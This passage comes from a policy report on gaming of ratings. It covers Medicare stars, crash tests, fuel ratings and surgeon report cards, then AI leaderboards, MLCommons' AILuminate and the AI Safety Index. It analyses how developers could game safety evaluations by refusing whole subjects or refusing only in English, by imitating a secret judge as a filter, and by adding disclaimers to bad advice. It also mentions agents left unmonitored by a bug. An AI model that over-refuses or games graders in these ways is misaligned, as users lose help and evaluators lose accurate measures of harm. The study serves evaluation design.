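These gains are simulated, since no regulator has tried the scale, and the simulations leave out the bonuses that insurers now receive for good ratings. Those bonuses start at four stars, which creates a very large jump in payments there. AIR's *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (2026) cites one insurer's claim that it lost $375 million in bonuses for 2025 because a contract got 3.5 stars when it should have got four.

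With so much at stake, a few insurers also merged their contracts to manipulate their scores for a year, according to Vatter's draft. Others went to court. Axios' *Medicare Advantage payment debate targets quality ratings* (2026) reports that Clover Health won a ruling worth about $120 million against its 2026 rating, and that the government appealed in July. By then, the government had already recalculated every plan's 2026 rating. An evaluator whose marks affect this much money needs a quick appeals process and rules that will hold up in court.

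People disagree about whether the stars have improved care overall. Axios describes mounting evidence that they haven't, and critics on both the left and the right want to abolish the bonuses. But *Subsidy Design, Price Setting, and Quality Provision* estimates from 2010 to 2017 data that tying subsidies to quality raised both quality and welfare. Vatter's evidence on new measures doesn't settle this, because a plan can improve quickly on a measure that has just begun to count while neglecting something else. The government simplified the ratings in 2026, and by late July it had sent a proposed rule for 2028 to the White House for review.

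### Crash tests and the untested side

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, began rating cars on a new frontal crash test called the small-overlap test. A car going 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with a quarter of its width, on the driver's side. Many models did badly at first, and carmakers redesigned them.

In 2016, the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned the top rating for the passenger side, and one would have received the lowest. Some manufacturers had visibly reinforced just one side of the car. The institute introduced a passenger-side rating the following year.

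The stronger driver's side was a real improvement, and every car has a driver, so carmakers had some reason to start there. But Lazear's theory of announced tests predicts the rest of the pattern. The institute could have avoided much of this by choosing the side at random once a model was on sale. It would still have crashed one car per model, but a carmaker that reinforced only one side would have had an even chance of a bad rating.

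AI developers could respond to a narrow test in the same way. If an evaluator tests only in English, for example, a developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests in English and do little about other languages.

### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel-consumption rating. Then the European Union set emission standards based on laboratory tests, and several countries tied car taxes to the same results. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compared the laboratory ratings with the fuel cars used on the road.

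The gap between laboratory ratings and actual emissions was small at first but grew quickly. The policy summary of *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* puts it at more than 50% on average for 2014 models, which implies that about 65% of the improvement in laboratory ratings since the policy began was false. Across Europe, the difference between apparent and actual emission cuts was worth about $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, assuming each ton of carbon costs society $40.

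Car buyers may not have lost from this gaming. Gaming a test is cheaper than building a more efficient engine, and carmakers pass some of the saving on through lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers are better off over a wide range of assumptions, even if the false ratings fool them. Everyone who suffers from the extra emissions bears the loss. An AI evaluator therefore can't count on customers to expose gaming when the people at risk are not the customers.

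Penalties may help more. The International Council on Clean Transportation's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) compared several car markets and found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew most in the EU between 2001 and 2014 and comparatively little in the United States. It credits US enforcement, including fines for carmakers that misstate fuel economy, and notes that the EU had no central authority to order recalls or impose fines. This explanation is plausible, but the markets also differ in their tests and cars, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of penalties.

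The council also recommends basing standards on values that match average use on the road. This uniform correction would work tolerably well here because the gap grew by similar amounts for all carmakers. The theory of manipulable scores shows that it would mislead buyers if some firms gamed the test much more than others. Each carmaker could also still gain by gaming the test a little more than its rivals. The EU has since replaced its laboratory test and required new cars to record the fuel they use, so regulators can check fuel use directly. The equivalent for an AI system would be a count of harmful responses in ordinary use.

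### Surgeons and difficult patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing individual hospitals' and surgeons' death rates after heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that the adjustment misses. A surgeon could therefore improve a published result by operating better or by turning away patients who looked likely to die.

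Dranove and colleagues (2003) used records of older patients across the United States to compare these two states with others. They followed all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, so that a change in who got an operation couldn't distort the comparison. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led providers to select healthier patients for surgery, and the sickest patients did worse. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the study, the cards reduced social welfare because of this selection.

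Supporters of report cards point out that death rates after bypass surgery in New York fell once publication began. Better surgery could explain the drop, but so could surgeons avoiding patients whose true risk was higher than their records suggested. Dranove and colleagues measured only the first few years, and hospitals may have learned more from the data later.

The closest parallel in AI is a chatbot that gets a better safety score by refusing to discuss whole subjects. An evaluator could follow the heart-attack study and judge the outcome for everyone who asks, including those the chatbot turns away.

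### The Federal Reserve's stress-test models

The results of the US Federal Reserve's annual stress tests help determine how much capital each large bank must hold. The Federal Reserve used to publish the recession scenario behind each test and a general description of its models but keep important details secret. In December 2024, it announced that it would seek public comment on a plan to reveal more, and banking associations sued over the existing process the same week. In October 2025, its board proposed publishing the models in full and inviting comments on them and on each year's scenario.

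Banks argue that secret models make their capital requirements swing unpredictably from year to year and that outsiders can't correct errors they can't see. Leitner and Williams' theory suggests that secrecy may also discourage useful lending. Opponents of the plan, including Michael Barr, a board member who voted against it, fear that full disclosure will let banks tailor their portfolios to the test. Banks might also copy the official models, neglect their own, and then all miss the same risks.

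Researchers could look for gaming by checking whether banks move into assets that look safer in the published models than in the banks' own loss records. If lending also grew in areas where banks had held back only because they were unsure how the test worked, disclosure would have removed some needless caution.

### The cases compared

| Case | Policy | Response in real quality | Gaming found | Theory it supports or contradicts |
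|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles hygiene cards | Three grades, with exact scores below 70 | Unproven, since illness fell as much in nearby counties | Scores bunched at 90, probably because of lenient inspectors | Supports the prediction that rewards jump at a boundary; doesn't show that public grades reduce harm |
| eBay badge | Pass/fail mark with a higher bar | Better service from sellers who regained the badge; no clear change overall | None measured | Supports extra effort near the bar; no sign that sellers who failed gave up |
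| Medicare stars | Nine levels, with cash bonuses from four stars | Quick gains on newly counted measures; overall effect disputed | Merged contracts | Supports multitask theory; simulations favour coarse grades over exact scores when competition is weak |
| Small-overlap crash test | Announced test of one side | Better protection for drivers, with passengers often left behind | Reinforcement of the tested side only | Supports the prediction that firms neglect hazards outside an announced test |
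| European fuel ratings | Exact laboratory results tied to taxes and standards | About a third of the measured gain was real | A growing gap between laboratory and road | Supports the prediction that strong rewards encourage gaming; contradicts the idea that buyers must lose from it |
| Surgeon report cards | Published death rates, adjusted for risk | Worse outcomes for the sickest patients | Avoidance of high-risk patients | Supports multitask theory; contradicts the idea that more information always helps |
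| Federal Reserve stress tests | Proposed publication of full models | Too recent to judge | Too recent to judge | Could test whether disclosure causes more gaming or removes more needless caution |

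## Observation: what AI leaderboards and safety graders have shown

Some AI graders have published results for long enough to leave a record. The best evidence on gaming comes from leaderboards that rank models by how capable or well liked they are. Safety graders have mostly published grades without an independent measure of harm to check them against, so their record is better evidence of how companies respond to grades than of whether AI systems become safer.

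### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million of these contests to audit 243 models from 42 developers.

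"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that a few developers could test several private versions of a model at once and didn't have to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, while Google tested ten. Including a separate leaderboard for images, Meta tested 43. Reka, a start-up, tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

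A developer that publishes only its best version benefits from luck and learns which version voters prefer. Singh and colleagues ran two live tests of how much this could matter. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two real candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

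Each score had a margin of error of about 20 to 30 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, two copies of one model would score about 12 points apart on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. Luck alone can therefore move a model past several rivals. The gap between the two candidates has a 95% interval of about 4 to 72 points, so voters probably preferred one of them, but the test doesn't show by how much.

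The paper also gives two conflicting simulated estimates of the gain from selective publication, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The live tests fit the smaller estimate better. If versions typically differ as much as the two candidates did, the best of ten would score about 50 points above the average and the best of 20 about 63 above it. If their scores differ only by luck, the best of ten would score about 17 points above the average.

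Fresh votes after release would remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from choosing the version Arena voters like best, which may be no better for anything else. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different mixtures of data with a fixed training budget. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena rankings, but there was little benefit on other tasks.

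Private versions also helped developers collect such data, since each one received more prompts that its developer could record. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, had received 30% combined. When the researchers entered three versions of their own instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Each private attempt on the Arena thus gave a developer both another chance at a lucky score and a larger sample of the test, which are separate problems in the theories of retries and leaked tests.

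The organizers' stated rules didn't fully describe what they did. They listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had, without notice, almost stopped appearing in contests. In December 2024, the organizers published a policy that promised to show models at a consistent rate. The researchers believe their complaint a month earlier partly prompted it. Yet in early 2025, some OpenAI and Google models appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while Reka's models never appeared in more than 3.3%. Publishing a rule doesn't commit an evaluator to following it if the evaluator can depart from it unnoticed.

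Several of the researchers, including the first author, work at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the Arena, so they have a stake in the findings. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. Many of the contest records are public, so others can check part of the evidence.

They mainly recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. They also suggest limiting each developer to, say, three private versions at a time. A limit alone would reduce the problem but not end it, because the best of three identical copies would still gain about nine points.

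### A search for gaming across many benchmarks

Chatbot Arena may be unusually easy to exploit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs of gaming across many benchmarks at once. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark is

*σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function *σ* keeps the score between 0 and 1.

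If developers tune their models for the benchmarks they advertise, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. The researchers counted a benchmark as a target if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. Among benchmarks created since 2024, they compared nine targets with ten others. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the targets, which is between two and three months of progress at the rate they estimate for leading models.

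To check whether chance could explain this gap, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. Random splits often produced gaps as large, with *p*-values from 0.10 to 0.37 (average 0.22). The study therefore found no statistically significant sign that developers were optimizing for particular benchmarks or reporting scores selectively.

That is weaker than evidence that they weren't. A rough calculation from the average *p*-value suggests that the test could distinguish the gap from chance only if it reached about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress. The researchers also chose to collect data on models that weren't heavily optimized for a particular benchmark, which makes sense for measuring general progress but may have excluded some of the worst cases. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

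The two studies are compatible. Ho, Denain and colleagues give some reason to doubt that gaming has greatly inflated scores on widely reported benchmarks as a whole, but an average over many models and benchmarks can hide one developer's success on one leaderboard, which is what the Arena study examined. Neither study measured gaming on safety tests, where refusing to answer is often another way for a developer's model to raise its score.

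### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

Whether gaming succeeds also depends on how a leaderboard combines its results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each task in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the models. A developer that trains its model on a task in effect bribes that voter to rank the model first. The paper then calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer would need to train on to reach the top.

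Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and the leading model scores 70 on each while a challenger scores 60. If training on a task raises the challenger's score on it to 100, the challenger needs to train on three tasks to get the higher average. If the leaderboard instead counts how many tasks each model wins, the challenger needs to train on five tasks to tie and six to lead.

Gordienko and colleagues did this calculation for real scores from MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models). The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

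| Way of combining results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

These medians include many weak models with no realistic chance of first place. Strong models need to train on fewer tasks to get there. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could lead on average score after training on at most five subjects. Under the last rule in the table, one model (5%) could, and it must be the model already in first place, since that model needs no training.

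The researchers also prove that, under the last rule, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on can be extremely hard. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because their software found exact answers for both benchmarks.

The calculation assumes that a developer can reach a perfect score on any task it trains on without doing worse on the rest. Real training is less reliable, so the figures are better for comparing rules than for predicting what a developer would need. The study doesn't estimate how many developers train this way.

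Scoring a model by how many rivals it beats can leave large safety improvements unrewarded. If a developer reduces its rate of dangerous answers from 30% to 3% but every rival is at 2%, its rank doesn't change. A model's result also depends on which others are in the comparison. Partly for that reason, Stanford's HELM, which had initially counted rivals beaten, chose average scores for one of its leaderboards in 2025. An evaluator could keep exact failure rates and make narrow gaming harder by requiring a minimum result on every hazard, though weak developers may then give up.

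### Practice tests and a hidden final at MLCommons

AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, combines many of the policies discussed so far. Developers know its 12 hazard categories and its grading rules, and they can practise before the official test. MLCommons offers four versions:

- The demo uses a tenth of the practice prompts and a publicly available model to judge the answers.
- The offline practice test uses all the practice prompts, again with a publicly available judge.
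- The online practice test uses MLCommons' private judge and a random half or so of the full prompt set.
- The official test uses the hidden prompts and the private judge.

In the practice versions, developers can see how the judge classified each prompt. After the official test, they get only the grade report and can't review the prompts their system failed. MLCommons balanced the two sets of prompts so that a system should score about the same on both, and it asks developers not to train on the practice prompts. A large difference between a system's practice and official results could reveal that its developer trained on them.

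Luck in the official test matters less here than on the Arena. If a system gives violating answers to 1% of prompts, a test of 12,000 prompts will find about 120 violating answers, and chance typically changes that number by about 11. Taking the best of ten attempts, each with fresh prompts, would lower the measured rate by only about 14%, which would seldom change the overall grade. The grade for a single hazard depends on only 1,000 prompts, so taking the best of ten attempts would roughly halve the measured rate. That could be almost enough to raise a system from the middle of the Good range to Very Good.

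The published questions and answers about the benchmark set no limit on practice runs or official attempts. But if a developer changes any part of a system that affects the path from prompt to answer, MLCommons treats the result as a different system, so an old grade can't cover a new version. Each score also belongs to one release of the benchmark, and according to Ghosh and colleagues, developers that advertise an outdated result must label it obsolete. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official test.

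The judge is secret because a developer that had a copy could use it as a filter, blocking every answer that the judge would mark as a violation. The online practice test may weaken this protection, because a developer that collects thousands of the judge's decisions could, in principle, train an imitation to use as a filter. Such a filter would raise a system's grade but would make the system safer only where the judge is right.

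Ghosh and colleagues designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly marks many safe answers as violations, and the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade. This is a good reason to publish grades instead of exact scores, which would suggest more precision than the test has. These errors may also make the top grade, Excellent, impossible to earn. It requires fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 answers, so a perfectly safe system would miss it if the judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 1,000.

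The grading rules leave some easy ways to improve a result. On medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, the judge checks whether an answer gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. A developer could therefore improve its grade by adding a disclaimer to bad medical advice. The benchmark also doesn't measure usefulness, so a system that refuses everything would do well, although MLCommons expects such systems to be rare.

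The overall grade has the same weakness that Gordienko and colleagues found in averages. Suppose the reference system gives violating answers 1% of the time on every hazard and another system does so 2% of the time, which earns it a grade of Fair. If its developer eliminates violations on the four easiest hazards and ignores the other eight, the overall rate falls to 1.33% and the grade rises to Good. Buyers who read the published grades for each hazard would see that the other eight had not improved.

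Every grade except Excellent also depends on a standard that can change. It is set by the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Only the worse of their two scores counts, so one exceptionally safe small model can't raise the standard by itself. As small models improve, a system that never changes can fall from Good to Fair. This keeps some pressure on developers after they reach a grade, but it makes a grade harder to interpret years later.

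Developers have had only partial control over whether they take part. For the first release, MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them, while companies that sponsored the work could choose whether to be included. MLCommons later announced that it would give developers notice and a practice test before adding their systems. The policy, as announced, gives developers time to prepare but doesn't require their consent.

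MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit companies from publishing practice results. This stops a developer from advertising its luckiest practice run, but it also prevents buyers from seeing how many practice runs came before an official grade. Buyers don't need that number if the official test is hidden and precise, but they would need to know the number of attempts if official retakes became common. MLCommons could then publish it beside each grade.

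MLCommons has chosen a different policy for jailbreaks. It tests open-weight models on a draft benchmark of jailbreak resistance but leaves their names out of the report, as it does for all benchmarks still in development. This avoids damaging a company's reputation with an unreliable test, but until it publishes the names, buyers can't reward the more resistant systems.

### The AI Safety Index and its letter grades

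The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of systems. The July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and assigned letter grades. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six results.

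The evidence comes from public documents and a voluntary 35-question survey. Companies that don't answer the survey are still graded, and answering it is one of the indicators. The institute publishes the evidence, the survey answers and recommendations for each company, but keeps individual experts' grades confidential. Companies can therefore see from one edition what will probably raise their grades in the next.

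| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | None | F | 0.33 | No |

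The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. The theory of voluntary disclosure predicts this if companies with good practices have more to gain from revealing them. But answering could also have raised their scores, because an answer counts in a company's favour and gives the experts more evidence to credit. Z.ai, the lowest of the five, scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer.

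The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. This can hurt candid companies. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to its internal use of new models: outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The experts criticized this practice, and the institute recommended that OpenAI change it. Companies that disclosed nothing on the subject avoided that criticism, whatever their practice was. An evaluator could correct this by giving an unanswered question the same mark as the worst plausible answer.

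Small differences can also change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the boundary of 2.3. (One passage of the report still calls this score a C+.) If all seven experts had graded all six areas, one expert raising one area by a full letter would have added about 0.024 to the score and could have prevented the fall. Some areas had fewer graders, so one opinion may have counted for more. The institute publishes the scores beside the letters, which lets readers see how close a company came to the boundary.

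### Evaluators that report mainly to the developer

METR and the UK's AI Security Institute give developers much more detail than they give the public. The table compares their policies, described earlier, with those of MLCommons and the Future of Life Institute.

| Evaluator | What developers know beforehand | What they learn privately | What the public sees | Whether companies can decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
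| MLCommons | Hazards, grading rules and practice prompts | Practice results for each prompt | Named grades, overall and for each hazard | Some can, but MLCommons chooses others |
| Future of Life Institute | Indicators, earlier grades and recommendations | Little beyond what it publishes | Named grades, evidence and survey answers | They can decline the survey but not the grade |
| METR, working inside a company | A scope agreed with the company | Detailed findings | A report, sometimes with redactions | Yes |
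| UK AI Security Institute | Little about its exact methods | Weaknesses in their safeguards | Selected results, often without names | Yes, since testing depends on cooperation |

Companies can refuse evaluators that need access to unreleased systems or internal tools. MLCommons only needs to send prompts and receive answers, and the Future of Life Institute can work from public documents, so both can name a company that would prefer not to appear. This suggests that disclosure policy depends partly on access. An evaluator may have to publish less to get more access, unless a law or a large customer requires the company to cooperate.

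Advice from government institutes favours fuller reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED) for an international network of such institutes, recommends giving readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. Anonymous results don't meet that standard for buyers, who can't use them to choose between developers.

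### What changed after companies were graded

The AI Safety Index is meant to change companies' behaviour by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its two-page summary. It has appeared four times since November 2024, which should have given companies enough time to make at least the easier improvements.

Of the eight companies graded in both the third and fourth editions, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. Meta's grade rose after it ran more tests on its models, offered rewards to outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks, and published a more detailed safety framework, which sets out how a company will identify and limit severe risks. Five companies, including xAI, published fuller frameworks.

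These frameworks became longer without becoming much more binding. The Future of Life Institute reports that they still rarely contain numerical thresholds, a weakness it had identified in earlier editions. They also often leave unclear who has the authority to stop a release. Repeated public criticism was evidently not enough to make companies fix these weaknesses, and doing so would restrict their choices more than adding a chapter on risk assessment does.

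Over the same period, the four companies with the highest grades (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Such pledges would restrict them more than most commitments. Some of the companies made a pause depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic kept its C+ and Meta's grade rose, although the experts criticized both for weakening their pledges. This can happen because the grade averages 37 indicators, so many smaller improvements can make up for withdrawing one important pledge. The theory of multitask incentives predicts that companies will work on whatever raises the total with the least effort. If the institute considers a pledge essential, it could cap the grade of any company that withdraws it.

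The pledges also show a limit of reputational pressure. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, and a slightly better grade is worth much less than that. The grader can't make up for this loss by changing its grading scale. A law that binds every competitor could prevent the loss, because complying would no longer put a company behind its rivals.

Published policies can differ from conduct as well. The experts gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta some credit for the quality of their whistleblower policies, but found that the companies' records didn't match those policies. They were especially critical of Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticizing it. An indicator that counts policies rewards a company for writing one, so an evaluator needs separate evidence of how the company treats people who use the policy.

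Survey participation also fell, with only five of the nine companies taking part. xAI was absent for the first time since the Index began. A company that expects a poor grade whatever it says may see little point in helping the grader, but nobody outside xAI knows whether its December grade affected its decision.

### Change after a grade and change because of it

Meta improved after receiving a D, but that doesn't show that the D was the reason. The latest edition of the Index added indicators for safety incidents and military use and had a new panel member, so some grades could have changed even if the companies had done nothing. The experts may also have expected more of companies because AI systems had become more capable.

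Legal duties may also explain the fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies published them as American and European deadlines approached, and lists new laws in California, New York and Illinois. The pattern across companies fits this explanation better than it fits an effect of the Index. The five companies with frameworks are the only ones of the nine that are based in the United States or have American parents. Taking part in the survey predicts less, since xAI has a framework but didn't answer, while Z.ai answered but has no framework. Other differences between American companies and the rest, including pressure from customers, employees and one another, could also explain the pattern.

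The evidence that the Index increased disclosure is stronger. Its survey covered questions that companies' public documents didn't answer, and the Index published the replies. Some of what the experts learned about internal policies at Google DeepMind and Meta came from the survey. The ratings of Chinese cities likewise first led officials to publish more. Inspections then increased and pollution fell, but nobody has yet shown an equivalent effect on AI systems.

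Private findings give clearer evidence that disclosure caused a repair, at least when the repair is small. When METR found a bug that had left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than a day. The finding concerned one specific defect, and the fix came too quickly for a new law or a change in public opinion to be a plausible explanation. A repair can rarely be traced to a public grade in this way, because a grade summarizes many practices and companies respond over months.

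One quick repair doesn't show that private reporting works better than public grading. The bug was easy to fix, and Anthropic had invited METR in, so it probably wanted to know about such problems. Cases where a company ignored a private finding are also less likely to become public, especially when the company can influence the report. To measure how often private findings lead to repairs, evaluators would have to record every serious finding when they report it and later publish how many the company fixed. The details could stay confidential.

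The Future of Life Institute could test its own influence more directly. Its website lists changes that would improve each company's future score with "relatively modest effort". Before the next edition, it could draw up a longer list for each company and publish a random half of it. If companies made more of the published changes than of the unpublished ones, the recommendations would have caused the difference. With nine companies and perhaps ten changes for each, the institute would have about 90 cases, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

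The two new indicators allow a weaker test that needs no experiment. Vatter found that Medicare insurers improved quickly on a measure once it began to count, especially those that had been doing badly. The institute could check whether companies with poor records on incidents or military use now improve more than companies with better ones, compared with the trend before 2026, which it would have to reconstruct from public records. It should expect some improvement by chance, because a company that had an unusually bad year for incidents will often have a better one next, whatever its grade.
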